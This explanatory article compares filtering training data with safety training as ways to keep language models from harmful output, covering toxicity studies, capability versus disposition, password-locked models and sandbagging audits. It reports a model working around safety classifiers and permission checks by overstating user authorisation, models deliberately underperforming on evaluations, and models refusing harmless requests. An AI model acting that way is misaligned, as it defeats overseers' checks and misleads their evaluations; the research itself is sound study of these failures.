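# Training Language Models to Avoid Harmful Output as an Alternative to Filtering

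## What are the two ways of keeping a language model from producing harmful text?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Some of the text it can write is harmful, from racist abuse to advice on making a weapon, and developers have two broad ways of changing a model to prevent this. Data filtering removes unwanted material from the text the model learns from, in the hope that the model never becomes able to write harmful text. Safety training lets the model learn broadly and then teaches it to refuse or otherwise avoid harmful output.

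Safety training is the established method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, calls it a core component of modern language models. Filtering aimed at dangerous abilities has a shorter record, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that researchers had mostly neglected it.

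### How developers make a model

Development starts with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large corpus, much of it scraped from the public web, and has the model predict each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network affect one another, so that the model gives the actual next token a slightly higher probability. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The corpus is too large for anyone to read. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University, notes that it is often hundreds of terabytes and that even the developers generally don't fully know what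 it contains.

Pretraining produces a base model by rewarding accurate prediction of text, whether or not the text is harmful. If the corpus contains abusive forum threads, a model that predicts them well can also write them, and it will tend to do so when given text that looks like the start of one. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on a language model of the same name, reports that the more toxic the opening the model was given, the more likely it was to produce a toxic continuation.

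Pretrained models can produce toxic text even from harmless prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) gave five pretrained models the beginnings of sentences and scored what they wrote next. When the beginnings were non-toxic, each model's probability of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was near or above one half, though the chance on any single attempt was lower. One of the five had been trained only on Wikipedia, and it did about as badly as the others when prompted. The paper concluded that developers would have to steer models after pretraining. The models in both studies are old and weak by present standards, but base models are still trained on the same kind of prediction.

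A base model is also a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, as if writing an exam paper. Post-training, which covers all the later stages of training, teaches it to answer. One method is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which people or other models write example requests with good replies, and the model learns to predict the replies. If an example request is harmful, the good reply is a refusal.

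Good demonstrations are not available for everything, as Ji and colleagues point out, so developers also train on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's outputs. A separate reward model learns from the rankings to score any output by how much people would probably like it. The developer then adjusts the language model, over many rounds of trial and error, towards outputs with higher scores. If people rank refusals above compliant answers to dangerous requests, refusals score well and become more frequent. The method needs a lot of human labour. In 2022, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, hired 40 contractors to create and label one such set of preferences.

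Anthropic, another AI company, developed a variant called Constitutional AI that relies on far fewer human labels. Its researchers write a list of principles, and a model uses them to evaluate and revise outputs, so much of the feedback comes from AI. The company still works from a written document. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, post-training aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution".

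Refusal training is the part of safety training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. It doesn't have to come after the rest of the assistant's training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model from late 2026 whose developers trained one version of their pretrained model for safety and another for general ability, then combined what the two had learned in a single model.

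Rathi and Radford argue that pretraining gives a model capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that post-training mostly brings those capabilities out in a usable form. If they are right, a model trained to refuse a question could usually have answered it before that training.

### One request, three places to stop it

A developer can act on the training data, on the model's behaviour, or on the deployed system's inputs and outputs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models that work on protein sequences instead of words, sorts safeguards similarly. The differences show when a user asks a model for help making a dangerous pathogen, and a full and correct answer would bring the user closer to making one.

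A developer can filter the training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched a corpus for documents containing several terms from a list drawn from dual-use biology, meaning biology with both legitimate and harmful uses. In one version, a small classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) then restored the flagged documents it classified as harmless. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model.

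The weights of a model trained on the remaining data do not hold enough for it to produce the correct answer about the pathogen. Data filtering does not teach a model to decline, so without further training it may give a long, wrong answer. Rathi and Radford saw roughly this when they filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. On health questions like those people type into search engines, an AI judge rated the answers of the models with the most precise filtering ten times less correct than those of an unfiltered model. These models were small, and medicine is a much broader subject than pathogen-making, but a model trained without pathogen data would probably fail in a similar way.

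A safety-trained model has learned from the documents. It refuses harmful requests, perhaps offering to help with something safer, but it could still give the correct answer. For example, Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. For some of its tests during development, Anthropic also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model that has no safeguards.

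With an output filter, the model may write out the whole answer, but a separate classifier checks the text and blocks it before the user sees it. Many such filters also check the request and can act before the model writes anything. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, along with flagged requests about cybersecurity, to a less capable model, and the system told the user. The company had set the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

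An output filter doesn't change the model itself. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers the more heavily guarded configuration to everyone and the other to organisations that apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This works only if the developer runs the model on its own computers. Barez and colleagues observe that once a developer publishes the weights, users can remove the filter. Any protection that stays with an open-weight model has to be in the weights, and only data filtering and safety training can put it there.

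Few developers use only one method. Rathi and Radford note that most leading laboratories do some basic data filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. A document useful for making a pathogen could therefore well have stayed in the corpus, and the developer would have to rely on safety training to deal with the consequences.

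Developers of specialised biological models have instead filtered the training data. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes animals and plants), and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes data filtering as the preferred safeguard for such models. One likely reason is that these models produce sequences and do not hold conversations, so there is little opportunity to train them to refuse requests.

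### Declining and not knowing

A user who asks about the pathogen once and gives up gets no usable answer in every case. The differences appear when the user persists, rewords the request, or obtains the weights and trains the model further. A refusal then has to withstand the user's attempts to undo it, while a user facing a filtered model has to find the missing knowledge elsewhere, which is sometimes not hard. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone placed it in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

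Filtering training data also affects legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher who asks the filtered model a related question gets a poor answer too. Because the developer has to filter before the most expensive stage of training, mistakes in the filter are expensive to correct. Whether filtering also damages unrelated abilities seems to depend on how it is done. Ji and colleagues cite an early study in which filtering made harmful text less likely but lowered the model's scores on standard tests. O'Brien and colleagues, who had a narrower target, saw no such loss.

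Safety training keeps the knowledge available to the vaccine researcher, and the developer can revise it without repeating pretraining. But the model has to distinguish the researcher from the attacker, often from the wording of the request alone. The knowledge also stays in the weights. Barez and colleagues relay an argument that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. How safety training compares with filtering depends largely on how easily that suppression can be undone, and on whether a filtered model has fewer harmful abilities to recover.

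### Four kinds of harm

The pathogen request is mainly a request for harmful knowledge, meaning precise facts that a person could not easily work out alone. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn such facts from a small subset of their training documents. If so, a developer can keep the facts out by finding and removing those documents. Harmful knowledge is therefore the most favourable case for data filtering.

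Harmful skills are harder to filter out than harmful facts. Breaking into a computer system takes some facts, but also general competence in programming and in working through a long problem, which a model learns from an enormous amount of harmless text. A developer could not remove all of that text and still have a useful programming assistant. Models can also develop skills that nobody set out to teach them. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and related models on a prediction task from gene-therapy research for which it had not explicitly trained them, and they outperformed specialised protein models. The company treated the result as promising for medicine and as a warning about misuse. The line between knowledge and skill is not sharp, and someone trying to make a pathogen would want both.

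Offensive style covers insults, slurs and other toxic language. It needs no rare information, which may be why the Wikipedia-trained model of 2020 still produced it. Filtering has a mixed record here. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models were trained on data without toxic or otherwise harmful content and then given safety training. Those models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful output than models trained on unfiltered data. Both studies propose that a model may need some grasp of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this holds for tendencies such as toxicity or going along with harmful requests, but doubt that it holds for precise scientific knowledge. They offer this as speculation, but it fits Bengio and colleagues' assessment that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

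A model can also misbehave without receiving a harmful request. Models now carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and they may deceive the user or get around a restriction while doing so. When Anthropic monitored the use of Claude Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Even more rarely, the model started helper programs with their permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. A model cannot avoid this kind of harm by refusing a request, because the request is harmless. It is also much less clear which documents a developer would have to remove than it is in the pathogen case.

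## What separates what a model can do from what it is disposed to do?

A model's disposition is what it tends to do in a given range of circumstances, while its capability is what it can do when someone competently tries to get it to. Safety training mainly changes dispositions and data filtering mainly changes capabilities, so comparing the two methods requires measuring both.

### Two measurements

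An evaluator can express a disposition as a probability, provided that the evaluator first states a distribution of prompts, meaning a collection of possible prompts with a probability for each:

Disposition(b, D) = the average of P(b | x) over prompts x drawn from D

Here b is the behaviour, D is the distribution, and P(b | x) is the probability that the model shows the behaviour in response to prompt x. The result means little without D. The same model might give dangerous answers to one in 100,000 prompts from ordinary users and to one in 20 from a determined attacker.

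Researchers often have to measure dispositions on prompts unlike those of real use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation in systems available up to mid-2025. They rated how well each study's findings would carry over to real deployment and gave none the top rating. They add that researchers may have no responsible way to create realistic conditions for testing the most dangerous properties.

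A capability is the best performance that anyone can reach within a stated budget:

Capability(t, B) = the highest score on task t that any elicitation costing at most B achieves

Elicitation is any effort, by prompting or further training, to bring out a capability that a model does not show by default. The budget for this effort might be a number of prompts, some hours of expert work, or the computation for fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small dataset. An effort that supplies the skill itself does not count. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French. Telling the model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt would supply the skill being tested.

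An evaluator can estimate a model's disposition more accurately by sampling more prompts. A capability is harder to measure because nobody can list every way of eliciting it. Any measured score is therefore a lower bound, and a low score may only mean that the evaluator missed a better elicitation method.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the two measurements can differ. Suppose a safety-trained model and a filtered model each receive 10,000 dangerous technical requests like those real users send. The safety-trained model refuses 9,990 of them, answers ten and gets eight right. The filtered model attempts all 10,000 and also gets eight right. An evaluator then tries to get the best possible score from each model on a separate technical test.

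| Invented example | Safety-trained model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests the model attempts | 0.1% | 100% |
| Share of requests with a correct answer | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Best test score with prompting alone | 35% | 1% |
| Best test score after fine-tuning on 50 examples | 88% | 4% |

Both models have the same near-zero disposition to give correct dangerous answers. Within the larger budget, though, the safety-trained model has a high capability to give them and the filtered model has a very low one. The comparison also depends on which behaviour is measured, since the first row shows that the filtered model almost always attempts to help and the safety-trained model almost never does.

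### What it means for a model to try

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) base their account of capability on the idea of an attempt. They begin with what they take to be the working view in machine learning, that a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, including the style of prompt and the procedure that picks each next token.

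They object that a model can succeed by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but this doesn't show that it can add. Memorised test answers create the same problem on a larger scale.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement that the model be "trying". On their account, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. By "trying" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, and the word implies no will or desire. If a model is trying, its output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing "plus" with "and" should not. The model that was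 told to output 57 fails this test, because its answer stays at 57 when the numbers change. An evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and judges the model on the rest.

By this test, a refusal is not an attempt to answer the question if the model declines in the same words when a user swaps one pathogen for another. Such a refusal is no evidence about whether the model could have answered, so a benchmark that marks it as a wrong answer confuses disposition with capability.

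Harding and Sharadin apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that this training makes the model try to use most harmful capabilities much less often, but that it would still succeed if it tried. They point out that the training makes few updates compared with earlier stages and usually penalises large departures from the original model's outputs. They also cite evidence that later fine-tuning can easily undo its effects.

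Their account has a problem with a hypothetical model whose training worked so perfectly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a human case of the same problem, Keith Lehrer's example of a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. The person would take one if they chose to, but they cannot choose to.

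Harding and Sharadin consider a revised account by Mandelkern and colleagues, under which an agent can do something only if some "practically available" action would lead to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this account incomplete because it does not explain what makes an action available. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest using the probability that the model assigns to outputs that would count as the action. This answer is clear, but it defines a capability partly in terms of a disposition.

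Stating a budget avoids the difficulty. The perfectly trained model has no capability for hate speech within any budget that allows only prompting, but it may have a great deal within one that allows fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin would describe this differently, because they treat a fine-tuned model as a new model. But they accept that if very little fine-tuning produces a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it, and they propose measuring how hard the skill is to elicit by the computation required.

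### The glass in its packing

The idea that something can hide a power without destroying it is older than language models. On a simple analysis, an object is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) presents a counterexample from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, in which a glass surrounded by packing material would not break if struck but still seems fragile. Johnston calls the packing a masker.

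Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen dispute the example, arguing that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but only disposed to break when struck without its packing. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead argue that the glass is fragile because it would break in a suitable proportion of all the situations in which something strikes it. Their approach is similar to measuring a disposition over a distribution of prompts. Its main difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each situation, which an evaluator of language models settles by stating the distribution.

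An output filter is much like the packing around a glass. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output, and conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such output while the filter masks it. The model and filter together, however, lack that ability.

The comparison with a packed glass fits trained refusal less well, because the refusal is part of the model's own weights, whereas the packing is separate from the glass. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask one of the object's own dispositions. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* develops Choi's suggestion that dispositions cannot be masked from inside the object, and several others, including Randolph Clarke, have argued against Choi's view. If Choi is right, a glass whose own structure kept it from breaking would not be fragile, and a model whose own weights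 make it refuse has no hidden disposition to comply.

This is a good reason to say that a refusal masks a capability rather than a disposition. Safety training changes what the model is disposed to do on the prompts people normally send. The philosophical dispute does not settle how much effort it takes to undo that change. It could take seconds, like pulling foam off a glass, or much more work, like reversing the toughening of toughened glass in a furnace.

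### Models built to hide a skill

Hidden capabilities are difficult to study in ordinary models because researchers do not know in advance what those capabilities are. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues got round this by hiding skills on purpose. They fine-tuned a capable model on example answers that came from a strong model when the prompt contained a password and from a much weaker one when it did not. The resulting "password-locked" model performed well with the password and badly without it. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password, and compared the result with the model's score with the password.

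They did this for writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The locked models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by present standards. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. The multiple-choice exam needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise.

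Demonstrations from one locked subject also restored performance in other subjects the researchers had locked, in some cases even when each subject had a different password. But demonstrations from a subject they had not locked did not work very well.

Elicitation did not always recover the model's full performance. Fine-tuning never brought the model's score on explaining mistakes in code up to what it achieved with the password, probably because the model could not imitate the reference explanations well. Demonstrations from a weaker model, which were often wrong, raised the locked model's performance above the weaker model's but left it well below its own best, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this result weakened the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier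 Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the skill in writing code and explaining mistakes, but it worked poorly for mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model then produced almost no correct solutions to reward.

Fine-tuning may hide a skill only superficially. To check, the researchers trained tiny models on a made-up task of applying simple functions to strings of digits, and locked some of them from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked afterwards, though the total was still small.

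A password lock is artificial, and capabilities in real models may be hidden in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained the locked models to perform the hidden task especially well, which may have made that ability easier to recover. The experiment still shows that a model can look incompetent under ordinary prompting and need only one example to become competent again.

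Later work applied this distinction to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately suppresses a capability during an evaluation. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. Meinke and colleagues found that some models underperformed strategically without being told to. A developer may mistake such a model's low score for a lack of capability when it reflects a disposition to underperform.

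Marks, Cundy and Bloom (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. The auditors could examine the models' behaviour and internal workings and train them further, but they could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. Prompts did not reliably elicit the hidden skill either. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought the sandbagging models up to full performance.

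This confirmed the 2024 result in a setting with opposing teams. However, training sometimes raised the scores of the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding a capability. As a short-term measure, Marks and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on examples of the evaluation task before trusting its score.

Response patterns might offer another clue that a model is hiding what it can do. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea psychologists use to detect faked memory problems. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing should get about a quarter right. Someone who gets far fewer right must know many of the answers to avoid them. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured particular answer positions rather than systematically avoiding the correct option. *Option-Order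 Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* reports the same tendency in Llama-3-8B and warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern of answers.

Sandbagging is also a problem for Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test. A model that always gives the same plausible wrong answer to a question, and a different wrong answer when the question changes, would pass as trying and failing. Harding and Sharadin anticipate that behaviour may not be enough and that evaluators may have to look inside the model, but this is not yet a simple remedy. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that detectors that read a model's internal activity vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

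### From suppression to removal

A capability that one demonstration can restore has clearly not gone away. Suppression means making a capability unlikely to show while it remains recoverable. Removal means changing or building a model so that regaining the capability costs about as much as learning it anew. They are the ends of a scale, and a ratio gives the position on it:

Recovery ratio = cost of regaining the capability ÷ cost of learning it afresh

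A ratio near zero indicates suppression and a ratio near one indicates removal. In the invented example above, the safety-trained model reached 88% after 50 examples. If the filtered model needed 20,000 examples to reach the same score, the ratio would be 50 ÷ 20,000, or 0.0025, which indicates almost pure suppression. If the safety-trained model had needed 15,000 examples, the ratio would be 0.75, indicating that safety training had removed most of the capability.

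The comparison with a model that never had the capability is essential. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when fine-tuning undoes safety training, it is not always clear whether the fine-tuning brings out an old capability or teaches a new one. The same doubt applies to the harmless models that improved in the auditing game. If a similar model without the relevant knowledge improves just as much from the same training, the original model probably had little hidden capability to recover.

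One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on the best recovery method found so far, so a safeguard that looks like removal may turn out to be suppression when someone finds an easier method. Another is that it depends on which resources are counted. Computation is easy to count, but expertise may matter more. Someone who does not already know how to do a dangerous task will have trouble getting good demonstrations of it, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that poor demonstrations recover less of the capability.

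### Should hard limits be a separate goal?

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop treating capability control as part of alignment. By alignment they mean making a model follow human intentions and values, which depends heavily on context. An explanation that is appropriate in a classroom may be illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control, in their definition, sets limits that hold in every context and against people who try to get around them. Their example is detailed practical guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, which they would forbid no matter who asked.

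They would enforce such limits through the training data, the model's weights and the deployed system together. They say that training on demonstrations or preferences mainly suppresses capabilities, while filtering and some methods of deleting knowledge are meant to remove them. But they cite recent evidence that deleted knowledge can leave recoverable traces. They also suspect that capability control causes most of the loss in performance that people blame on alignment, and point to models that refuse harmless requests. They concede that this is hard to tell because current training mixes capability control and alignment so thoroughly.

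The distinction between flexible alignment and fixed limits is not sharp. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, show that researchers use "alignment" for several different ideals. One is that a model reliably does what its developers intend, which can include obeying an absolute ban. Another concerns whether future systems will pursue undesirable goals of their own, which has little to do with how a user phrases a request. A trained rule can therefore be absolute in content, but the model follows it only with some probability, which may fall when an attacker chooses the prompts.

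Dual-use knowledge is harder for the proposal to handle. A ban on instructions for enhancing pathogens is easy to defend, since very few people have a good reason to get them from a chatbot. But Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that vaccine developers also need the virology behind those instructions, and that a model might work out a forbidden answer from permitted facts. A developer who wants to remove the capability completely therefore has to decide how much virology to remove with it, and that decision depends on who will use the model and for what.

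In computer security the overlap is greater still. A defender may need a working attack to test a repair, and a criminal could use the same attack. A model that always refused to write attacks could not help the defender, but if it relied on the user's stated purpose, the criminal could lie. Anthropic partly avoids both problems by offering Claude Mythos only to organisations that apply. The rule still depends on context, but the company decides who qualifies, so the model does not have to guess a user's purpose from a prompt. This arrangement requires a model that is able to write working attacks.

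Siddiqui and colleagues also answer critics who think that knowledge in large models is too interconnected to remove without damaging general reasoning. They reply that even imperfect removal is worthwhile if it makes a capability harder to elicit, because most attackers have limited resources. This is a reasonable defence, but it accepts that an attacker with enough resources could still elicit the capability. How hard that needs to be depends on the harm and on who might be willing to make the effort.

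## Why train a capable model to avoid harm instead of filtering its data?

Filtering seems safer because no user can talk a model into sharing knowledge it never learned. To justify training a capable model to avoid harm instead, a developer has to show that filtering is too expensive or makes models behave worse. Supporters of this approach make four main arguments: labelling a huge corpus is expensive, the harmfulness of a text depends on its context, filters also delete harmless text, and a model has to know what harm looks like to avoid it. The strength of these arguments depends largely on whether the developer is worried about offensive language or dangerous knowledge.

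### Where the proposal came from

Rathi and Radford cite a short blog post, Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), for the view that a model may need undesired knowledge to respond to it properly. Wu gives the example of an anti-racist language model, for which a developer could remove racist documents from the training data. A user could still ask the model for an essay defending a racist claim. The quality of that essay would depend on how well the model generalised from other essays and from statements similar to the claim.

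Wu suggested keeping the racist documents. The model would learn knowledge in pretraining and behaviour in fine-tuning, where the developer would encourage it to argue against the racist claim. Wu compared this to raising a child, while admitting the comparison was imperfect, and said parents should teach children about racism and how to combat it, not just shelter them from it.

Wu also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because a better model could infer the intent behind a racist essay without having seen similar ones. Wu expected fine-tuning to work better, because a better model would need fewer examples to pick up the values the developer wanted. The post contains no experiments, and Wu had no strong opinion about what developers should do at the time.

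The central idea is at least seven months older than Wu's post. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried to make chatbots trained on Reddit conversations safer. They argued that a chatbot trained only on clean conversations would cope badly with an abusive user, because it would never have seen such language and their models often copied what the user wrote. Abuse was also common. In one study they cite, people used almost 30 times as much profanity with a chatbot as with another person.

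Their solution was to "bake in" safety. When a classifier flagged an exchange in the training data as offensive, they kept the offensive message but replaced the reply with a safe one, such as a suggestion to talk about paddleboarding. Ordinary filtering would have deleted the whole exchange. They report that the resulting chatbot was safer than existing ones and just as engaging. However, they warned of the approach's main weakness, which is that a model exposed to offensive language in pretraining can reproduce it later, even if the fine-tuning data is clean.

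In June 2021, Solaiman and Dennison, two researchers working at OpenAI, showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that changing a model's behaviour could take very little data. They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with these positions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly.

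Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning dataset was about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). GPT-3's training data was 570 gigabytes, almost five million times as large.

Human raters scored the models' answers to 40 test questions by how well they matched the written positions. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals, and the largest models improved most. The largest original model had the highest average toxicity score of any size, while its fine-tuned version had the lowest. To check whether good prose alone would have the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. This also reduced toxicity, but not as much. On most tests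 of general ability, the largest fine-tuned model stayed within 1% of the original's accuracy.

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the fine-tuning data, so the models were generalising. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the models were drawing on similar good answers in the pretraining data. If so, the 80 examples mostly made the models more likely to use what they had already learned. This fits Wu's distinction between knowledge and behaviour.

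The test was easy, though. All the questions were in English and used the same question-and-answer format as the training examples, and nobody tried to trick the model. When the researchers looked at which words the models associated with different religions, some of the smaller fine-tuned models still linked Muslims with terrorism. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can cheaply change how a model ordinarily behaves, but it gives little evidence of how the model would respond to determined attackers.

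### Is it cheaper to label behaviour than a corpus?

Part of Solaiman and Dennison's argument was that the right behaviour differs between applications, and that training a large model from scratch for each one "is not scalable". Finding enough text that reflected the desired behaviour would be hard too. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) also describes modern training corpora as too large to filter in fine detail. A small team, by contrast, can write and check 80 answers.

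This argument is weaker now than it was in 2021. A developer can label a sample of the corpus, train a small classifier on it and use the classifier to sort the rest, so nobody has to read the whole corpus. This took O'Brien and colleagues less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. Other AI models can label the sample, as they did for Rathi and Radford. Safety training also now uses far more than 80 examples. Even Wu considered fine-tuning the harder option, because it needs high-quality data, probably with people involved, and requires difficult decisions about how the model should behave.

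Correcting safety training still takes much less compute than correcting a filter, because it doesn't require pretraining the model again. Solaiman and Dennison tested their model, found topics it handled poorly, added examples and fine-tuned it again.

Rathi and Radford suggest a partial solution for a filter that deletes too much. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data for the general public, then train a copy on the dual-use text the filter removed for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer, though still expensive for an attacker. One round of pretraining could then serve both groups, but this approach would not help if the filter had let harmful text through.

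### The same text can be harmful or harmless

A racial slur can appear in an abusive message, a court judgment or a history of segregation. A developer who filters the corpus has to decide whether to keep each document before knowing who will use the model or why. With safety training, the developer can teach the model to explain where a slur comes from but not to use it against someone.

People also disagree about what counts as offensive. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had at least three people judge whether each model-written text was toxic. Their agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers called this fair and similar to earlier studies. A toxicity filter therefore has to enforce one answer to a question people often disagree about.

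Safety training requires these judgements too. The developer has to decide which replies are acceptable, and the model has to apply that decision to users whose purposes it cannot check. Wu considered it an advantage that fine-tuning makes developers confront such questions, but they may still answer them badly.

Context also matters less for knowledge that almost no user needs, such as how to make a pathogen deadlier. For dual-use knowledge, Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right, because the developer cares more about what the model does for its users than about the knowledge it contains. They still consider filtering the safer option for now, because they think current post-training safeguards are weak.

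### What toxicity filters throw away

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind measured the side effects of filtering. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and others on three filtered versions of it. They filtered the documents with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be toxic. The mild filter removed documents that scored above 0.2, the medium filter those above 0.1 and the strict filter those above 0.05.

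In the table below, the toxic output columns give the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Filter | Documents kept | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
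| Mild | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Medium | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Strict | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering made the models less toxic, and human raters confirmed this. The strict filter removed 78% of the documents in C4, even though only about 0.6% of them had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Most of the deleted text was therefore probably harmless by the classifier's own scores. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Filtering also lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%.

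The mild filter reduced toxic output considerably and hardly affected loss on clean text, so the damage came largely from filtering too strictly. But the model trained on mildly filtered data still often produced toxic text, especially after toxic prompts. Filtering the output worked better and required no change to the training data. When the researchers let the model trained on unfiltered data generate up to four outputs and used another classifier to choose among them, toxic output fell to 5% on non-toxic prompts and 31% on toxic ones.

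Filtering also harmed the model's predictions more for some demographic groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, but filtering raised the loss most for this text. Tweets in African-American English were already harder for the model to predict than tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77, and filtering widened the gap.

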